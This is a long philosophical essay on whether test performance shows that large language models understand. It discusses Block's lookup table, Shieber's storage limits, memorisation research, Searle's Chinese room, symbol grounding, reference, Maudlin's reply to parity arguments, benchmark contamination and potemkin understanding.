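The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, the atoms would run out at twenty words.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, which the programmers could handle with a few stock replies. But even if only ten of the 10,000 words could sensibly come next at each point, 10⁵⁰⁰ strings would remain. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) lets the questioner type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. With fifty exchanges,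 the tree needs more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branches.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is supposed to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, however large the machine would have to be. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the same answer on Daily Nous, and it is correct as a point about definitions.

Block also suggests that something like his machine might really exist. Matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, and then the tape could fit inside a human head. Or a smaller machine might combine some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. These are claims about what is physically possible, so evidence from physics and engineering can count against them.

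### How long a real table could last

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point and asks what a real machine could do. A machine that stored replies only to the questions it would face would need very little memory. But if the examiner chooses questions unpredictably, success on those questions is evidence about all the others. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible questions, the probability that it gets more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen questions right is less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about one in 500 for 100 questions, and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

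Shieber then works out how much storage this general ability would take. The number of texts that someone might plausibly write doubles with each bit of information in the text. At his estimates of 5 bits per English word and 200 words per minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. A table of N bits can therefore cover a test of at most

t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds

Doubling the table's size extends the conversation it can cover by only one bit, or 0.06 seconds. Shieber imagines filling the universe with storage, one bit in each of the smallest volumes that quantum theory allows. This table would cover about 140 words, less than a minute of conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) recalculates this as 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time signals need to cross the store. A store one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in every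 cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

Infinitely divisible matter would not make room for the lookup table. Shieber cites the holographic principle, a result from work on quantum gravity, under which a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside divides.

Dennett had suggested a similar solution to Block, adding to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered with a dilemma. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail too, since our own methods may only postpone it. If it need only postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify. On Shieber's numbers, a pure table postpones the explosion only by seconds, so at least that version would not qualify.

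But Block is right that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber disagrees with him about whether behaviour can show that the condition is met. Given some very weak assumptions about physics, it can, because a machine that passes a long and unpredictable test can answer far more questions than it has room to store answers for. It must therefore use the same stored material to answer many different questions. Shieber says this does not prove such a machine intelligent, since some other argument against the test might succeed.

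Alexander Pruss (2024) would make the size limit part of the test by restricting the machine's memory to within a factor of about ten of human memory. He gives the example of a chess machine that stores the best move for each of about 10⁴⁰ legal positions and does no thinking about chess. His rule would exclude that machine, but applying it would require an estimate of how much a person can remember.

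The theory of computational complexity, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives only limited help with this objection. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) uses the lookup table to show that, in principle, some program could pass any Turing test of limited length. Whether an efficient program could pass is a further question. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence that every such program must be essentially as inefficient as the table, which would mean that no feasible computer could pass. He adds that this would be extremely hard to prove, because mathematicians can't yet prove much better-defined claims about the minimum resources a problem requires. A real machine would have to be more efficient than the table to pass, but no theorem establishes how much computation it would need, let alone that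 it would need a world model.

### Whether the table might be intelligent after all

McDermott doesn't think people are entitled to Block's intuition about the toaster, though most share it. He asks where the table came from. If a team of actors had to imagine what Aunt Bertha would say in each case, the table is a recording of their thoughts, and the questioner is talking to them after a delay. He excludes that case and supposes instead that psychologists had a program that modelled Aunt Bertha well enough to converse as she would. The program can reach only a finite number of states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could work them all out in advance and lay them out as a tree. This tree would be Block's table, and nobody would have thought up any of the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program, and concludes that we should credit it with whatever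 mental states we credit the program with.

This is a good reply to anyone who calls the table stupid only because each lookup is simple, since the steps of any program are simple. But I think the conversion destroys something important, as one of McDermott's own examples shows. A questioner says his name is Pradeep and later asks what his name is. An ordinary program can store the name in one place, as a small representation of whom it is talking to, and use it wherever it is needed. The table has separate sets of branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, with no shared part that holds the name, only a great many separate answers that happen to agree. This is a reason to agree with Block about the table, but it doesn't apply to systems that reuse what they store.

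### What an LLM's size leaves open

An LLM with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights. By Shieber's method, a table of that size could cover about 44 bits of English, which is fewer than nine words. People routinely give LLMs whole documents. So no LLM is a full lookup table, which rules out such a table as a rival explanation of what LLMs do.

An LLM can still store many specific answers. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave LLMs the beginnings of passages from their training text and counted how often the models continued the passages word for word. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorised at least one percent of its training text. Larger models memorised more, and all the models were more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the training text.

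Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured how much language models can memorise by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on real text, they memorised until they reached this limit, then memorised less of each passage as they began to generalise. If the figure holds for much larger models, LLaMa-3.1-405B could store about 1.5 trillion bits. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, so it could store only about a tenth of a bit per token. It could keep some passages exactly, but for most of its training text it could keep only what many passages have in common.

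Whether an LLM retrieved an answer must therefore be judged separately for each answer. Shieber's statistical argument holds only if the developers could not prepare for the questions. He warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics the machine can already handle, and the transcript looks as impressive to outsiders as an honest one. A published exam that ends up in the training data has the same effect unintentionally. Retrieval is a much less plausible explanation of success on new problems, such as ARC-AGI-3's games.

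Critics of LLMs now have in mind something closer to Block's hybrid machine, which combines some stored conversations with a bag of tricks. McDermott objected in 2013 that nobody had found a short list of tricks that would work, and that the chatbots of the time were ridiculously easy to expose. LLMs weaken this objection, because training can find an enormous number of rules that no programmer would have thought of. But McDermott also remarked that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If the tricks are very general, critics face the same problem as they do with very clever recombination.

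A system that adds numbers correctly could be using something between a lookup table and a proper method. A table of all sums of two numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries, too many for any LLM. The method children learn at school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A loose collection of heuristics would fit just as easily, such as one rule that gets the last digit right and another that estimates the size of the total. On many sums, the heuristics would give the same answer as the school method. To tell the two apart from their answers alone, you would choose sums on which the heuristics should fail, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, where carrying changes every digit.

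## The objection that symbols alone carry no meaning

Even if tests showed that a program adds by the school method, the philosopher John Searle would still deny that it understands addition. He argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that you can follow rules for marks on paper without knowing what the marks mean. Block's table seems stupid because it computes so little, but Searle applies his argument to every program, however much it computes.

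### The man in the room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this fact. The program relied on a "script", a handmade set of information about what happens in restaurants. The script was a small world model in the broad sense.

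Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back his answers. Eventually the rulebook and his use of it become so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but in English he knows what the stories and questions are about.

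The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the core of this into two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle uses "strong AI" to name the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he allows that an artificial brain might think too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. He denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. His general reason, given in 1984, is that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, while minds have contents, or semantics, and syntax is not enough for semantics. The Chinese room is his evidence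 for that last claim.

If Searle is right, step 3 of the argument for machine understanding fails, and so does the direct inference from performance. The man in the room has the whole restaurant script in front of him, but it doesn't help him understand, because to him it is just more squiggles. On this view, finding a world model inside an LLM would be like opening the room and finding the script, and would not show that the LLM understands.

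### Whether the whole system understands

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and the data, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. To the suggestion that a subsystem of the man understands, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if input, output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

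Memorising the rules proves less than Searle thinks, because the man could fail to understand Chinese even if something in him understands it. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, observes that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations to let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one. David Cole imagines people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, and the man's ignorance is no evidence against it.

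A defender of strong AI can therefore reject premise 1 as worded and claim that running the program creates understanding, but not in whoever runs it. Searle complains that this begs the question, and he has a point, because Copeland and Cole show where the understanding could be, but the only reason to think it is there is the quality of the answers. His comparison with the stomach is much weaker. You can call food "information", but no way of interpreting a stomach's contents would yield sensible answers to whatever someone chose to ask.

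### Robots, water pipes and artificial neurons

Other critics agree with Searle about the room but suggest that a computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle points out that these critics have already given up the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only manipulating symbols.

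The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle's argument shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of connection between a camera and a mind, and that another kind might be right. This is a good objection, because you can see even though no cell in your visual cortex knows that its input comes from your eyes. So Searle is right that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but whether a machine with the right connections could understand remains open.

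Another proposal is that the program simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close the valves. Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding. He doesn't say what those powers are. Zenon Pylyshyn challenged him on this by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view you would at some stage stop meaning anything by it, and it is hard to say at which neuron this would happen or why.

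Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the room. In their parody, a man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is making waves, but far too slowly for anyone to see. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle has likewise slowed computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. An LLM that uses a trillion weights for each token performs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations to produce it. A person working by hand at one operation per second would need more than 60,000 years for a single token. Slowness does not rule out understanding, as Tim Maudlin argues in reply to such critics. Still, someone who pictures a man with a rulebook has not pictured anything like this process, and should not be very confident about what it could produce.

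### How we know that other people understand

Supporters of the other-minds reply argue that behaviour is your only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves just as well, you must credit it with understanding too. This is the parity argument again, and Turing's polite convention rests on the same appeal to consistency.

Searle answers the reply in one short paragraph. He writes that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have cognitive states, not how he knows that they have them. He thinks the room has shown that computation and its output can exist without understanding, so he must be attributing more than computation and output. He refuses to "feign anesthesia" by pretending to doubt that people have minds, since psychologists take minds for granted just as physicists take physical objects for granted.

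What a state is and how we detect it are different questions. A doctor who reads 39 degrees on two patients' thermometers will conclude that both have a fever. If she then learns that one of them dipped his thermometer in hot tea, she withdraws that diagnosis and keeps the other, although the readings are identical. This distinction is all Searle needs against someone who defines understanding as the right behaviour. Someone who treats behaviour only as evidence already accepts the distinction, and will ask what reason there is to discount an AI system's behaviour, as the tea was a reason to discount the thermometer reading.

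Searle answers this elsewhere in the paper, where he considers a robot that behaves just like a human being and has a computer simulation of a brain in its head. He agrees that it would be rational, "and indeed irresistible", to credit this robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would change our view once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He says we attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves.

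Searle accepts behaviour as evidence but thinks that knowledge of the mechanism can defeat it. His argument is more threatening than Block's because he means the room to represent what happens in every programmed computer, not an improbable exception. To answer him, you have to dispute his verdict that nothing in the room understands.

One reason to dispute this objection is that explaining behaviour without mentioning meaning does not normally show that meaning is absent. If neuroscientists one day explained everything your neighbour says by the firing of her neurons, you would not conclude that she had never understood a word. The mere presence of a program cannot defeat the evidence from behaviour either, because Searle grants that people also instantiate any number of programs. He would answer that your neighbour's brain has the causal powers that produce understanding, as you know from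 your own case, and that a program by itself has none. But this answer assumes his conclusion about the Chinese room, which the evidence from behaviour was supposed to help us assess.

Martians raise the same difficulty. Like Block, Searle allows that they might have minds and calls this an empirical question, but it is unclear how he would investigate it. If talking to the Martians would be enough, then talking to a machine should provide at least some evidence that it has a mind. If we first had to check their brains for the right causal powers, we would not know what to look for.

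In later work Searle connected understanding closely with consciousness, which clarifies what he thinks we attribute to other people. If understanding a sentence requires a conscious grasp of it, no test of answers could prove that a machine understands, or that a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers an evolutionary problem. If unconscious creatures could say and do all the same things as creatures that really understand, natural selection could not have favoured real understanding, because mates, predators and fellow tribe members could not have detected the difference. This is not decisive, because consciousness might just be how our brains came to produce the behaviour. Searle's later argument does not affect anyone who credits LLMs with understanding only in the sense that leaves out consciousness.

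Asking an AI system whether it understands is no help. ChatGPT's training text contains opinions on both sides, and in 2024 it gave both answers. It first said that it understood English words and then, when the questioner brought up Searle, said that his argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning.

Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt think Searle refutes the claim that whatever passes the Turing test must, as a matter of logic, understand, but not the claim that someone could program a computer that meets our ordinary criteria for understanding. Their assessment is fair, and the parity argument needs only the second claim, together with a reason to keep applying those criteria once we know how the machine works.

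### What connects a word to a thing

Searle asks whether anyone in the room knows what the characters mean. A related question is what makes the characters mean anything at all.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill. The Harvard Gazette's explanation is that the ant knows nothing about Churchill, lines or sand. Putnam's own principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states it, is that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. The difference matters for LLMs, because a system might lack the knowledge and still have the causal connection. Neither explanation implies that there is some task an LLM will fail, since the ant's line would not be a picture of Churchill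 even if the likeness were perfect.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who read them. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would send you to more characters that you didn't know. A codebreaker might still manage it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. Someone learning a first language this way would have neither, and Harnad thinks they could never get from the characters to what they mean. He proposes grounding some elementary symbols in the senses. A system learns which features of the images on its retina or camera reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. It can then combine grounded symbols into new ones. If it has also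 grounded "stripes", learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes will let it recognise the first zebra it sees.

This implies a testable claim, that a system with ungrounded symbols cannot pick out the things its symbols stand for. A system that receives only text can't point to a horse. Harnad's more interesting claim is that building a complete symbol system and then plugging in a camera would not fix this, because picking out the right objects is nearly the whole problem of cognition. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this. They took a language model already trained on text, left its weights unchanged, and trained only a linear map from the output of a separate image network to the language model's input. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. The image network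 did the difficult visual processing, as Harnad would expect, and the results were best when that network had learned from captions. But a map this simple could hardly have worked if the model's arrangement of words had nothing in common with how things look.

### An octopus and a parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply this worry to language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can send something like "Great job!",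 and she will supply the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her. She writes that she has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus has no idea, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to the things those words refer to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system which sees only the expressions cannot learn this relation. They thus add a claim about learning to Harnad's problem, and they predict that such a system's lack of understanding will show when a situation is new enough. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could solve such a problem.

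The arithmetic prediction was wrong. Within months, LLMs trained only to predict text could add small numbers, and today's LLMs would very likely also give the islander sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas an LLM has trained on survival manuals, accounts of bear attacks and many descriptions of sticks. Text contains much more information than the thought experiment suggested. Bender and Koller can still maintain that the LLM doesn't know what its good advice is about, but then they are no longer predicting a failure, and their argument is much more like Searle's. Their claim also covers only models "trained only on the task of string prediction" (quoted in Rapaport), and few of the LLMs people now use fit that description.

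The name "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their unexamined training data. They describe a language model as stitching together linguistic forms according to how these combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. They say we are fooled because we understand language by imagining what the speaker has in mind, and we do this automatically even when there is no speaker. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this habit to seeing faces in clouds.

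The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with older chatbots like ELIZA but persists with LLMs. Freire and colleagues answer that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more persistent impression may just be a stronger illusion. Because we tend to imagine a speaker, we would be inclined to credit an LLM with understanding whether or not it understood, so the inclination by itself is poor evidence. But this tendency does not explain how an LLM answers hard questions correctly.

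### Whether an LLM's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the premise that LLMs receive only meaningless strings. They describe Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano. Luke reads one sentence, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts this to a friend. Gödel proved it. Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his one substantive belief about Peano fits only Gödel. Its history connects the name to Peano, through a chain of uses that leads back through a community of speakers to the man. Similarly, if you can't tell an elm from a beech and you point to an elm and say "That's a beech", you have said something false about beeches, because your word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

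The strings in an LLM's training text have such histories too. An LLM's "Peano" comes from text by people whose use of the name leads back to Peano, whereas ants that happened to spell the name would have no connection to him. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether an LLM belongs to our linguistic community, and they don't claim to have settled it. Perhaps a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a word as others do. It is unclear whether an LLM can have such an intention, though they warn against demanding more of it than of a young child.

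They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to converse, and types "Get me out of here!" Most of us would think that his words refer. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is a person with wants of his own, which a sceptic doubts is true of an LLM. Cappelen and Dever (2021) also argue that AI systems' words can refer. They think philosophers based the standard theories of reference too closely on human speakers, and should revise those theories before applying them to machines.

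This reply works well against Putnam's ant and against any argument that a system that only ever sees strings cannot refer. It does not help much against Searle. The characters he hands out of the room refer to hamburgers through the history of Chinese, and he still doesn't know that they do. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish their question from Bender and Koller's question of whether a system can learn what words mean. Little follows from reference, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

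Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that reference is not the main part of meaning. We understand "unicorn" although the word refers to nothing that exists. On their view, a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an internal state that represents kiwis because of its connections to states for "bird" and "flightless". If this is right, a dictionary that defines words only by other words can still teach meaning, because the pattern of connections is most of what there is to learn. It would also undermine Searle's claim that syntax is never enough for semantics. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that knowing an LLM learned by predicting text is not enough to tell whether it grasps meanings. You would have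 to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

Conceptual role can't be the whole of meaning, though. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", but their words referred to different liquids. A natural response is to combine the two accounts, so that a word's history fixes what it refers to and its role fixes what a speaker can do with it. An LLM's words might then have both the right kind of history and the right kind of role, but Searle would still object that the LLM is not aware of either.

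### How much of the world is in the text

Colour is a good test of how much perceptual structure text preserves, because we know how similar different colours look to people, and a text-only model has never seen one. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) studied several language models that are now very old. They compared the distances between colour words inside each model with the distances between the same colours in a standard map of human colour perception. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, and it could then place other colours roughly correctly. It could still do this when they rotated the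 whole colour space, so it was not simply recalling codes from the web.

Text conveys some aspects of meaning better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' ratings of thousands of words with people's. The LLMs agreed with people most on qualities such as how pleasant or abstract something is, less on what it looks or smells like, and least on which parts of the body people use to interact with it. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities. Harnad would predict roughly this pattern if we read his theory as saying that grounding comes in degrees.

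These results answer one version of the objection, that text contains no information about how things are. They don't show that a model knows what red looks like. But people blind from birth learn many of the same relations among colours from conversation, and we usually say they partly understand colour words.

Leading LLMs now receive images as well as text. Usually, a network turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, which the LLM receives alongside the text tokens. Many LLMs also use tools. An LLM repairing a program can change a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. Its word "file" is then connected to files in much the same way as yours, since it can open them, change them and detect its mistakes about them. This is the most direct reply to Harnad's problem and the octopus argument, because it removes the isolation on which both depend. It also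 repeats the robot reply to Searle, who would point out that the image reaches the LLM as more numbers.

Cheryl Chen's requirement that a system be embedded in the world takes more than a camera to meet. She explains in the Harvard Gazette that when someone tells you it's raining, you assume they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin, and have perhaps been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. An LLM connected to a weather station could report rain more reliably than any of us without ever having felt it or been annoyed by it. If understanding rain includes knowing what those experiences are like, cameras and tools do not provide that knowledge. This view is plausible for rain, grief or hunger. It is much less plausible for prime numbers, because they can't be felt and a mathematician who had spent her life indoors would understand them just as well.

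## Whether the same test score is equal evidence in a person and a machine

Suppose a student and an LLM take the same exam on prime numbers and both get 95 percent. The parity argument, which the 2026 comment in *Nature* also makes, is that we should draw the same conclusion about both, and that demanding more of the LLM is "anthropocentric bias". The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that demanding more need not be bias.

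### Maudlin's reply

Maudlin agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, by inference to the best explanation. But such an inference should take account of everything we know, including that other people used an ordinary human brain and, usually, that they didn't look the answers up on a phone. He thinks we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have good reason, beyond the same output, to think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do. Present-day computers did not grow up or go to school, so for Maudlin the same answers do not justify the same conclusion about them.

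He compares this to judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a tree. Normally a quick look is enough. It would no longer be enough if you learned that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit and that the store might stock it. Your doubt would come from this new information, not from a prejudice against fruit.

Maudlin doesn't think that only living things on Earth can be intelligent. He would make the inference more readily for a silicon-based alien than for an LLM, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas a large team of engineers built the LLM.

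The fruit comparison supports tougher tests better than it supports refusing to judge by tests, since a suspicious shopper can cut the apple open or taste it. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him, he said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output. He added that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. Block's lookup table refutes only the claim that output logically guarantees intelligence.

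How much an LLM's origins should count also depends on what we can infer from them about its inner workings. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people draw on remembered experiences, an early grasp of objects and other minds, and concepts learned through education, while LLMs rely "solely on statistical associations learned from language". The histories do differ, but "solely" is also a claim about how LLMs work now, and a network could have learned something more general from those associations.

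Elisa Freschi, also on Daily Nous, points out that infants learn language from far less data than LLMs do. The *Nature* comment answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of two players whose level we already know. But the amount of training affects how well a test detects ability, because someone who has studied a million positions is more likely to have seen the one in the test.

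Some critics say the parity argument assumes verificationism, the view that a claim means no more than the observations that would confirm it. On that view, if two candidates perform equally well, there could be no further fact about which of them understands. The objection doesn't apply to people who treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding. They can accept Maudlin's rule about using all the evidence and still reject his verdict.

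### Training on human text

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, complains that the AI industry has turned a philosophical question into a "design brief". Developers build LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so he considers it circular to judge them by that resemblance. He would say an LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. He makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

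That exception applies to more cases than Salvaggio allows. Whether a proof is valid or a forecast comes true doesn't depend on how human the wording sounds. His charge of circularity is strongest where a test rewards sounding like someone who understands, as a friendly conversation does.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make a related point about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. An LLM has trained on many human descriptions of feelings, so we would expect it to talk about feelings as we do whether or not it had any. But when an injured animal tends its wound, we know it isn't copying descriptions of pain.

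The point applies only partly to understanding. You could describe a toothache convincingly in other people's words without ever having had one, but their words won't give you the answer to a new problem in number theory unless you can use them to work it out.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how one rule can lead to different conclusions about a person and a machine. Let U be the hypothesis that the candidate understands the subject. Then

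P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) P(U) / [P(pass | U) P(U) + P(pass | not U) P(not U)]

We assume even prior odds, meaning that before the test the candidate is as likely to understand as not. The pass rates are invented.

| Candidate and test | Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without | Probability of understanding after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Machine, similar items in its training | 90% | 30% | 75% |
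| Machine, new unpublished problems | 90% | 5% | 95% |

We apply the same formula to the same result but reach different conclusions about the person and the machine, because a machine that has trained on similar items is more likely to pass without understanding. So Maudlin is right that unequal conclusions need not reflect bias. But the calculation also shows that using problems the machine cannot have seen would remove most of the difference.

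You might also have a lower prior for machines. If you think there is only a one in ten chance that the machine understands, a pass on the new problems raises this to 67 percent, not 95, and you would need more tests to reach 95. A defender of parity can reasonably ask what justifies the low prior.

Several tests can make up for the weakness of one. With the 30 percent pass rate, three independent passes would raise the probability from even odds to 96 percent. But the passes would not be independent if the training text contained items similar to those in all three tests. A machine that could pass one test without understanding could then probably pass the others in the same way, so the second and third passes would add little evidence.

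### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Nobody knows what these pass rates really are, and they depend heavily on the test. Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 LLM benchmarks to support an old complaint that computer scientists mostly fail to define the ability they want to measure or to provide evidence that their test measures it.

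Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories, can overstate or understate an LLM's programming ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and uses OpenAI's audit of this benchmark to explain away high scores. OpenAI found that LLMs from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which strongly suggests that these were in the training data. An LLM could therefore pass from memory. But OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

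Contamination also affects multiple-choice exams. Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial LLMs could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data. They claim only that testers can rarely rule out contamination when a model scores high.

Testing models on new problems helps, but the difference between their scores on new and old problems is hard to interpret. When SWE-bench Pro was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes code that is not publicly available, but as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, its tasks were also longer and harder, so the difference does not show how much of the score on SWE-bench Verified came from memory.

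### Potemkin understanding

Even an exam made entirely of new questions could mislead us if LLMs get things wrong in ways that people don't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first explain why exams work for people. A teacher can test whether someone understands haiku by asking only a few of the possible questions, because people misunderstand haiku in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the three lines have five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

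To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the right interpretation. LLMs have their own set of possible interpretations, Fₗ. If Fₗ is the same as the human set, Fₕ, the exam works for LLMs too. If it isn't, an LLM might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

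"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also says that human benchmarks are valid for LLMs *only* if LLMs misunderstand things in the same ways people do. This is too strong, because an exam might also expose misunderstandings that people don't have. The exam is valid for LLMs if no wrong interpretation in Fₗ, the set of ways an LLM might interpret a concept, would pass it, and it takes an experiment to find out whether any would.

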